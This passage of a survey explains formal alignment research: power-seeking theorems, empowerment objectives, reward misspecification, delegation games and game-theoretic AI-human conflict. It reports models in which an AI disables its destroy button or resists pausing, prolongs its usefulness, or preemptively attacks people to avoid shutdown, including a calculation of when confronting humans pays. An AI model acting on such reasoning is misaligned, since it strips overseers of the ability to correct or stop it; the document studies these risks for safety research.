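Forbidding overlap made the short-sighted agents less opposed, because it gave both a reason to keep apart. An agent next to another then loses one of its possible moves, which is a large loss for a short-sighted agent. In one pair of positions, when overlap was allowed, H had a POWER of 0.680 with A beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with A further away at a junction, where A had more options. When overlap was forbidden, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so H was better off with A at the junction. A also had less POWER when the two were adjacent.

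For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the opposition worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and if H is inside, A can trap it by standing at the exit. A's POWER was highest in the states where it was two steps from being able to trap H, and H's POWER was much lower there. Harris and Suo report that the advantage of blocking appeared fairly suddenly once γ rose above 0.9, but they do not publish the data for this.

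Trapping H in the corridor helped A, even though it was not part of A's goal, because H could then no longer change the joint state in ways that A would have to work around.

### What produces the opposition

A smaller model makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Its figures are illustrative calculations, not a published result. H permanently picks one of two rooms, and A permanently picks one of two other rooms. Each of the four combinations has its own random reward between 0 and 1 for each agent. H learns while A picks at random, so it chooses the room with the better average. A then chooses the better of its own rooms, given H's choice. For comparison, A can also be confined to one room:

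| | A confined to one room | A free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| **H's POWER, unrelated goals** | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| **A's POWER, unrelated goals** | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **POWER of both, identical goals** | 0.67 | 0.78 |

As in the grid, A's freedom hurts H when their goals are unrelated and helps H when their goals are identical. H can pick the better of two known rewards when A is confined. But if A is free and has an unrelated goal, it chooses without taking H into account, so H can pick only the better of two averages.

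If H's reward instead depended only on which room H is in, H would get 0.67 whether or not A was free. The same change to the 3 × 3 grid would make ρ_P exactly zero, because H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's cell, and the 81 joint states contain every combination of cells once. The −0.5 therefore comes from assuming that each agent's goal depends partly on where the other is. Harris and Suo acknowledge that when A moves to another cell, H faces a completely new set of rewards.

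The assumption that every joint state has an independent reward is partly reasonable, because people care about what AI systems do to the world they share. But it makes A's position matter as much to H as H's own. Someone who wants a cup of tea usually doesn't care where a robot stands, as long as it doesn't block the kettle. If H cared only about its own position, A could still block H in the maze where the agents cannot overlap, so some opposition might remain there. Harris and Suo did not run that version.

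H's inability to adapt matters as much. If A chooses first in the small model and H responds, H can pick the better reward for whichever room A is in, and gets 0.67 whether or not A had a choice. H no longer loses anything, although the goals are still unrelated. The results also depend on how A behaves while H learns, as they did at the junction. In early tests, Harris and Suo found that an H trained against a predictable A was easier to exploit than one trained against a random A.

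The threshold of 0.2 depends on how they mixed the goals. Each A in their experiment either shared H's reward function completely or had an independent one, and none agreed with H in part. The POWER of every state at an intermediate ρ_R is therefore a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases. In the small model, H's POWER with a free A is

0.617 × (1 − ρ_R) + 0.783 × ρ_R

When ρ_R is above 0.3, this exceeds the 0.667 that H gets with a confined A. The threshold reflects how much H loses from an unrelated A compared with how much it gains from an identical one, and is not an estimate of what share of human values an AI system would need to have. Correlation is also a poor measure of agreement, because A may seek out the rare states where the goals differ.

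Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They ran hundreds of experiments and published a handful, all with evenly distributed rewards, but they expect real rewards to be sparse, with a few very large values. They also concede that the setup leaves out imperfect information, since A knows H's policy completely and H never considers A. If two agents wanted the same house but neither was sure what the other would do, each might start guarding materials, and a ρ_P of 1 would not show this.

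A positive ρ_P can also mask local conflicts. Two friends who build together in a game may benefit from most of the same situations, but they can't both mine the same block of gold.

### Objections to arguments from random goals

The conclusions from both the theorems and the gridworlds are based on large collections of possible goals. Critics have questioned how much these results can predict, because nobody builds an AI system by picking a reward function at random.

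In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad denies that agents will necessarily pursue whatever would help them reach many goals. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks the power-seeking theorems do not establish that AI systems would go to such lengths to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state that seeks power will not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

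In a Markov decision process, scruples of this kind belong in the reward function. Turner and colleagues count goals with a large penalty for taking control away from people, but give them no more weight than rearranged versions that apply the same penalty to some trivial state. They accept that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function that does not make harmful power-seeking optimal. The dispute is then about what training produces, which the theorems do not address.

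Thorstad thinks training is unlikely to produce goals bad enough for catastrophe. He grants that systems pick up unintended goals, as when a program that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the mistake in conversation, but it is weaker evidence about how a system trained to get results over many steps would act.

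In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and works out what standard decision theory then implies. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's present desires. To illustrate the first bias, suppose an agent can have outcome 1 for certain, outcome 2 for certain, or a coin flip between outcomes 3 and 4, and it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is the best option about 29% of the time, which is less than a third, because the average of two values is less likely to be extreme than a single value.

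This bias can work against seeking power. Gallow explains that an early step that opens up more choices is part of more of the agent's possible plans, which makes the agent more likely to take it. But those plans are also less predictable, which makes the agent less likely to choose them. He says he does not know which effect would be stronger in a given decision. Cappelen and colleagues point out that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of the system's goals, and they consider the question open.

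Another difficulty is that options can't always be ranked by how much power they give an agent. One job might bring money and another legal authority, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. Christian Tarsney concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that it may predict little if the agent's final goals are unknown. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the theorems' terms, an agent that could reach almost every state would have an option that contains a copy of nearly every other option.

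Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that any such argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In a Markov decision process, promoting a goal means raising the expected total reward, but a real system's goal might not be written as a reward function.

Turner also tried to drop the assumption of optimality in a follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The paper grants that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. It replaces optimality with retargetability, meaning that changing some parameter of a decision-maker can redirect it from one outcome to another. A simple example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, turns left if the number is 1, and otherwise turns right. The rule has no goal, but it turns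 right for five of the six numbers. A rule that always turns left is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Retargetability covers many more kinds of system, including ones that learn from experience, but it does not answer the objection about random goals, because the theorem is still based on counting settings. For example, if developers always set the number to 1, the rule always turns left. Using the theorem to predict an AI system's behaviour therefore requires evidence about which settings training tends to reach.

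### Human power as the AI's objective

If A's freedom can accidentally reduce H's options, a designer could instead give A the goal of increasing those options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI with this kind of goal. The AI does not know what people want and, unlike A in an assistance game, neither needs nor tries to infer it from their behaviour.

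They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The AI considers every goal on a long list and estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is the probability of achieving one goal. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin flips, each between two outcomes, can reach four goals with a probability of 0.5 each and has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable control count for more than a larger number of uncertain prospects.

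This measure differs from POWER in using H's likely behaviour, mistakes included, instead of an optimal policy. Heitzig and Potham start from a list of properties the objective should have and choose the mathematics to fit:

| What the objective should do | How they achieve it |
|---|---|
| Allow comparisons between people | Measure success as a probability, so that it lies between 0 and 1 for everyone |
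| Take human error into account | Model people as a mixture of habit and Boltzmann-rational choice |
| Reward A for making binding commitments | Assume people expect the worst action that A hasn't ruled out |
| Protect people with little power | Count a loss for a weak person as worse than an equal loss for a strong one |
| Limit trade-offs over time | Penalize uneven power between the present and the future |
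| Reduce the risk from errors in the measure | Have A favour better actions without always taking the highest-scoring one |

The formula protects the least powerful people very strongly. With the recommended setting, each person contributes −2^(−W) to the total, where W is that person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each contribute −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If one of them loses that bit, that person alone contributes −1. The other person's contribution is always below zero, so no gain in their power, however large, can make up for the loss.

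Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The AI treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can learn to behave helpfully without inferring the person's goal, at least in a world with one obstacle whose removal serves many goals.

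*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the formulas from explicit axioms and proves how the AI would behave in several simple situations. In one, the AI chooses how many options to offer H. Suppose H follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 3, values the option it wants at 1 and all others at 0, and each option achieves a different goal. With two options, H picks the one it wants 95% of the time and has 0.86 bits. With 100 options, H picks the one it wants 17% of the time and has 1.51 bits. The best number of options is e^β − 1, or about 19, which gives H about 2.4 bits. An AI that ignored human error would offer as many options as it could.

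The AI would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, each of the person's goals scores 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964, because most mistakes don't happen twice in a row. Asking a second time lowers it to 0.958, because the person now sometimes fails to confirm a correct order and has to start again.

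One drawback of the objective is that the AI may disable its own off switch. In the off-switch game, A waits because it can learn about their shared goal from H's decision. This AI ignores people's actual goals, so an order to shut down gives it no such information. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. For most values of the parameters, it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often or thinks they depend on it too much. An AI that overestimates its own usefulness would therefore have a reason to resist being paused.

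Heitzig and Potham name several other weak points. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Its model of the world could also contain convenient errors that make people look more capable than they are. They call for independent researchers to look for such failures, and note that people could disagree about who counts as human.

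The measure also depends on how the designer divides the world into goals. If an AI can open either five rooms that H will never want to enter or the one room that H needs, it opens the five, because it counts every goal equally. Listing the needed room as ten goals, one for each spot where H might stand, could reverse the decision, even though both lists describe the building accurately.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts with no view of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to those that the evidence supports. Such an AI would open the room that H needs once it had seen enough of H's behaviour. But this requires inferring goals from behaviour, which carries the same risk that a wrong model of H leads the AI to the wrong goal.

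## How far goals agree, and what a gap costs

An AI system that learns H's goal from behaviour, or is given it by a designer, will usually end up with a slightly different goal. How much H loses depends on where the two goals differ and how hard A pursues its own. Correlation, the most familiar measure of agreement, doesn't reflect either factor.

### High correlation, worst outcome

Suppose A picks one of 100 states and the game ends. This case is an illustration, not a published result. H and A give 99 of the states the same rewards, from 1 to 99. They disagree only about the last state, which is worth 100 to A and 0 to H. The correlation is the covariance of the rewards divided by their variance, which is the same for both agents:

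ρ_R = 783.75 / 833.25 ≈ 0.94

A picks the last state, and H gets the worst possible outcome. With 1,000 states and the same pattern, the correlation rises to 0.994, but H still gets 0.

H would do better if A pursued its goal less hard:

| A picks at random from | H's average reward |
|---|---|
| All 100 states | 49.5 |
| Its ten best states | 85.5 |
| Its two best states | 49.5 |
| Its single best state | 0 |

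Correlation weights every state equally, so a disagreement about the one state A seeks out barely lowers the correlation. This is another reason not to treat Harris and Suo's threshold of about 0.2 for ρ_R as a general safety standard.

### Distances between reward functions

Correlation can also show a difference between two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. For example, penalties for staying in a room can cancel a bonus for entering it, as in the earlier case of the wrong discount factor.

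Changes of this kind are called potential shaping. A designer assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward for each move from s to s′. In the discounted sum over a whole path, these additions cancel except for a term for the starting state, which no policy can affect.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, EPIC first converts both reward functions to a standard form without shaping, then computes a distance from their correlation:

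distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change it. Calculating it exactly requires the reward for every possible transition, so this is feasible only in small environments.

EPIC does not solve the problem in the 100-state case, where the distance is only 0.17. *STARC* (2023) sets a stricter test. If two reward functions are close, an agent that maximizes one should not lose much reward under the other. The paper proves that no distance built like EPIC passes. One reason is that EPIC also compares rewards for transitions that cannot happen in the environment. If H and A agree about 98 rooms that nobody can reach but rank the two reachable rooms in opposite orders, the distance can be small even though A always picks the room that H ranks lower.

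STARC distances take the environment's transitions into account. Skalse and Abate used one to bound how much H loses when the model of H is wrong. H's loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The constant depends on the environment and can be large. In the 100-state case, H loses the full gap at a distance of 0.17, so the constant must be at least 5.8. With 1,000 states, it must be at least 18. A distance small enough to rule out a large loss in a small environment may therefore not rule it out in a large one.

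### When the objective leaves something out

A's goal may differ from H's because a designer left out things H cares about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to contracts that omit contingencies. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such an omission harms H.

In one model, a state consists of L attributes, and the human H wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the AI system A can increase one attribute only by reducing another. A's objective, called the proxy, covers only some of the attributes. A keeps changing the world to increase the proxy, either until it reaches its maximum or without end.

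Their main example is a system that recommends content. H values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and H's utility is their sum. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With starting values chosen here for illustration, the system passes through these states:

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | H's utility |
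|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. It then keeps increasing the proxy even after the trade becomes bad for H. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a poor guide once people optimize it.

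In this example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that H's utility falls below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

- Among the feasible states that give H at least a given utility, no attribute can be arbitrarily high or low. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for H.
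- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The proof starts from the assumption that H's utility stays at or above some level u. Under the first condition, one of the states worth at least u to H has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, A can raise the score further by moving a little from an attribute the proxy leaves out to one it includes. The highest possible score therefore exceeds the score of every state worth at least u to H, so H's utility must drop below u as A approaches that maximum.

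For instance, suppose H values speed x and safety y, with utility 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), and x + y cannot exceed 0. H's utility is highest at x = y = 0, where it is 0. If A's proxy is speed alone, A might move to x = 3 and y = −3, where H's utility is −18, and then to x = 5 and y = −5, where it is −146. But if H's utility were x + y, A could trade safety for speed without limit and H would lose nothing. The first condition would fail, because H would find even extreme states acceptable.

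Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test based on sensitivity, which is H's gain from an attribute per unit of resources used on it. If utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the first condition holds when each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and the amount of resources each further unit uses never becomes negligible. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, which makes the theorem more worrying. But the theorem also assumes that A never stops optimizing and that nobody changes its objective.

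### Two remedies for an incomplete objective

One remedy is for A to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. If the proxy measures H's utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for H. In the recommendation example, this A would neither help nor harm H, because all resources are in use at the start and those spent on revenue and engagement are already divided between the two in the best way. The designer would also have to keep A from affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

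The other remedy is for H to watch the state and regularly send A a new proxy or switch it off. This is not enough if A can waste resources. A could destroy a large amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before H had time to react, so H gets the best guaranteed outcome by switching A off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that A reduces an attribute left out of the proxy only when this helps increase the proxy.

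H should then choose a proxy of the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Near the present state, any improvement in this proxy also improves H's utility. H has to update the proxy before A moves too far, so A must change the world slowly compared with how fast H reacts. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes at the start, but H must step in when all four attributes reach 5.

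Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. H gives A a proxy made up of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and A leaves the others unchanged. In the example, A could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. H's utility rises from 16 to 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that A must not hinder H from changing the proxy. Their model assumes that it won't, but the off-switch games show that an A with a settled goal may have a reason to resist. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences, human error and disagreement between people to later work.

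### Rewarding means as if they were ends

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small error of this kind can do a lot of damage.

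Their example has three states, and A can choose to stay or move:

| State | H's reward per step | What happens if A moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | A reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | A reaches the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | A returns to the common state |

A can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but it always leaves the terminal goal after one step. H wants the highest average reward per step. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, always moving earns about 0.97 per step.

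Now suppose A's reward is the same as H's except that the instrumental goal is worth 5 instead of −1. The correlation between the two reward functions is about 0.999. Staying at the instrumental goal earns A 5 per step, while always moving earns it only about 1.03, because each visit to the terminal goal means another long wait in the common state. A therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and H gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

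More generally, Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that mixes the reward in each state with the state's value, which includes expected future rewards. They prove that however small the share of value in the mixture, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2% is enough. Potential shaping avoids this failure because an agent that gets a bonus for reaching a useful state later loses it, whether the agent stays or leaves.

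Common methods of learning rewards from human choices can produce a mixture of reward and value. They typically assume that a person comparing two short sequences of behaviour adds up only the rewards within each, but people also think about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. Longer sequences lead to the mixture.

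In a 2018 experiment, programs learned reward functions for Atari video games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to the key.

A more serious, hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. An AI that learned to value the short exercises for their own sake might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would no longer need the AI. Similarly, an AI rewarded for steps towards its own shutdown could stay on to repeat those steps.

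The theorem about small errors applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. They leave testing this to later work, and say their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

### Two passengers and two cars

When several people each have an AI system acting for them, the systems can serve their own users badly or get in each other's way. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate these two failures in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each person (the principal) has one agent, and only the agents act.

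In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a beachfront road, and each road is slower if both cars take it. Sourbut and colleagues give the following payoffs, with car 1 or its passenger first in each pair:

| Car 1's route | Car 2's route | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
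| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. They would get 4 and 6 if car 1 took the beachfront. Teaching the cars to cooperate is not enough to ensure this, because their total payoff is equally high whichever one takes the beachfront, and if car 2 takes it, the passengers get only 3 each.

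Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Individual alignment:** how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's.
- **Individual capability:** how close an agent comes to its best response to the others.
- **Collective alignment:** how similar the agents' preferences are to each other's.
- **Collective capability:** how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest average payoff they could reach together.

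Individual alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In the version used in the experiments, it is about 0.24 for car 1 and 0.90 for car 2. Unrelated preferences would score 0.29.

They prove that the principals' average payoff falls short of its maximum by at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from misaligned agents. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The term in square brackets is the loss from agents' mistakes and poor cooperation. The agents' highest possible average payoff is w\*, their average in the worst equilibrium is w₀, and their average in the worst equilibrium when they make mistakes is w_ε. CC is collective capability, and the factor r\* converts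 the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale.

The remainder R arises because each agent can have the same preferences as its principal but express them on a different scale. If one car multiplied all its payoffs by ten, its preferences and individual alignment would stay the same, but two cars maximizing their total payoff would now favour its passenger. Even perfectly aligned and capable agents therefore guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result, one in which no principal could do better without another doing worse.

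A separate bound, based on collective alignment, limits how far the best achievable average can fall below the average if everyone could get their favourite outcome at once. For the cars, these two averages are 4 and 6.

The bounds can be very loose. The experiments define individual alignment as 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the agent's payoffs and the principal's. By this measure, the 100-state case, treated as a delegation game with one principal, scores a high 0.83. The bound on H's loss is then about 199, although H can lose at most 99.

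Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment made more difference than capability. The authors attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games. The bounds were looser in larger games.

They also tried to estimate the measures from samples of 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging an agent's capability requires knowing what else it could have achieved. An observer who sees agents only as a group cannot tell how well each would do alone.

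### Measuring misalignment across a population

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure disagreement in a mixed population of people and AI systems. They divide life into problem areas, because two agents may agree about one and conflict over another. The misalignment in an area is the average, over all pairs of agents, of

c × √(w₁ × w₂)

where c is the probability that the two agents' goals are incompatible, and w₁ and w₂ are numbers from 0 to 1 for how much each agent cares about the area. Overall misalignment is the average across areas.

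In one case study, the agents are a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For food, c is 0.1 for every pair because all three benefit when the shopper orders groceries quickly. For household goods, c is 0.9 for the shopper and the recommender because the shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases, while the recommender tries to increase the total at checkout. Misalignment is 0.09 for food, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall.

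Kierans and colleagues say that these scores match intuition, but they chose the conflict values and weights themselves. Averages can also hide a serious conflict. Their other case study covers a self-driving car and a pedestrian across eight problem areas. If the two conflict completely in every area, their misalignment is 0.70 for avoiding a collision with the pedestrian but only 0.21 overall, because the pedestrian cares little about most traffic rules. The model also leaves out differences in power, so an AI that can impose its goal counts no more than a person who cannot.

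### One AI for several people

A single AI system may also have to serve people who disagree. One approach is to give each person a fixed weight and have the AI maximize the weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that this can be inefficient if people have different beliefs about the world.

Suppose an AI system has 100 units of a resource to divide between Alice and Bob tomorrow. Alice thinks the probability of rain is 90%, and Bob thinks it is 10%. If the system splits the resource equally, each expects 50. If the system gives everything to Alice when it rains and to Bob when it doesn't, each expects 90. Both prefer the second policy, although it will leave one of them with nothing.

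Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what A has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Alice thinks rain is nine times as likely as Bob does, the ratio of their weights after a rainy day is 9 to 1. After a second rainy day, it is 81 to 1, provided they predicted that day independently of the first and with the same confidence. Pitis's weights also change over time, but only because people have different discount factors.

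The result depends on judging the policy by each person's original beliefs. After the first rainy day, Bob would want to renegotiate, so an AI that kept to the policy would have to refuse him. If Alice and Bob had first compared their evidence and agreed on a probability of 50%, they would have had no reason to bet. The shifting weights do not reflect how much anyone deserves, and someone who was badly informed at the start could lose almost all influence.

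In a multi-principal assistance game, A has to learn what each person wants, which Critch and Russell assume it already knows. In the original game, H has no reason to mislead a rational A, but several people with different goals may have a reason to. Suppose Alice values option X at 1 and Bob values option Y at 0.6, and neither values the other's option. An A that maximizes the sum of their values picks X. If Bob can convince A that Y is worth 2 to him, A picks Y.

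Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a version in which people first act for themselves and A learns from their choices. To mislead A, a person has to choose something worse for themselves. This makes deception less attractive but does not always prevent it, since a small loss at the start may be worthwhile if A will make many decisions later.

### The cost of reaching agreement

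Even honest, fully rational people and AI systems have to exchange information before they can agree. Nayebi, who proposed the separate reward for deference, examines how much they must exchange in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025). In the paper's model, N agents, some of them human, have to agree on M objectives, which means that their estimates for each objective differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

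Nayebi proves lower bounds on how many bits the agents must exchange in the worst case. These bounds grow with the number of objectives and the number of agents, and extra computing power cannot remove them.

The difficulty lies in the number of objectives, as a simple count (not Nayebi's proof) shows. Stating a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about 6 bits. If ten agents each do this for 1,000 objectives, they send 60,000 bits in total. A computer can handle that easily, but each person would have to give 1,000 careful answers. If every combination of 30 yes-or-no features of a situation has its own objective, there are more than a billion objectives, and no person could answer for them all.

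These are worst-case results, and people may need far less communication if they already agree on most things or if a few principles settle many cases. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is infeasible and recommends agreeing on a smaller set of objectives. But an AI system that optimizes only that set may sacrifice whatever the set leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

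## Conflict, bargaining and trade between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humanity (H) and AI systems (A) as two players in a game and ask how the law could change the outcome. The players have different goals, and they can fight, leave each other alone or trade. A can anticipate how people will react to it. It also has "moderate" power, which means that people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of defeating them.

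### Why both sides attack

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If a system's goals only partly match the company's, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, because a better-matched replacement could use the same computers. Courts and police would back the company. A system that foresees this has a reason to disable people first, and it may retaliate against anyone likely to take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of replacing the system, while much of the risk falls on everyone else.

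In the model, each player can attack the other or ignore it. H attacks by shutting A down, retraining it or taking total control of it. A attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers try to disempower the other side permanently, since a weakened opponent could recover and strike back. H's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | A attacks | A ignores H |
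|---|---|---|
| **H attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **H ignores A** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. H and A each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. They would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein justify the order with four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used, attacks destroy part of what there is to win, attacking is better than having to defend, and mutual attacks destroy the most.

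Other payoffs would give a different game. If a player that was attacked without fighting back got 1,500 instead of 0, each would rather submit than fight, and in equilibrium one would attack and the other would submit. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, peace would be an equilibrium too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a widely used model of conflict and the hardest to escape.

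### When confrontation pays

Saklakov (2026) calculates how costly a confrontation would have to be for A to avoid it. If A earns a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1%, the threshold is about 48.75. The following comparison gives that figure:

- If A accepts a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, it can expect 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25.
- If A spends one step without reward on a confrontation that removes the risk for good, it can expect 0.99 × 100 = 99, minus the cost of the confrontation.

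A therefore confronts people if doing so costs less than 48.75. This threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. With a 0.1% risk of shutdown, it falls to about 8. With γ = 0.9 and the original risk, A would not confront people even at zero cost, because losing a step outweighs the later risk of shutdown. A would also not confront them with γ = 0.99 if confrontation works only half the time and A gets nothing when it fails, since A would then expect only 49.5 from confronting them.

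Saklakov defines an "aligned" agent as one for which the cost of confrontation is prohibitive. Aligned agents therefore don't confront people by definition, so the model can't be evidence that alignment prevents conflict. Someone would still have to show how to build such an agent.

### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening A with legal penalties would not prevent an attack, because A already expects people to destroy it. They therefore consider giving A rights, starting with a right not to be deleted or forced to change its goals. People could still make A work for them. In the new game, H either exploits A or ignores it, and A either attacks or obeys:

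| | A attacks | A obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **H exploits A** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **H ignores A** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Compared with the original game, the right transfers 1,500 from H to A when H exploits A and A obeys. In the only equilibrium now, H exploits A and A obeys. H is safe only as long as it exploits A, because if H left A alone, A would get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by obeying.

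This peace is also fragile. A will attack unless the transfer is more than 1,000, and H will prefer to ignore A unless it is less than 2,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the transfer would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein also object that A has little reason to believe the promise. Everything A gains from this right comes at H's expense, so H will be tempted to withdraw it. If H expects A to grow stronger, H also has a reason to attack while it still can, and if A foresees this, A will attack first.

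### Contracts and property

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Suppose people have computing power that an AI wants, and the AI can design a vaccine that people want. Each side gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if neither does. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Without enforceable contracts, this is another prisoner's dilemma, and neither delivers. If a court can award damages so that each side gets 2 when only one delivers, delivering becomes the best choice for both.

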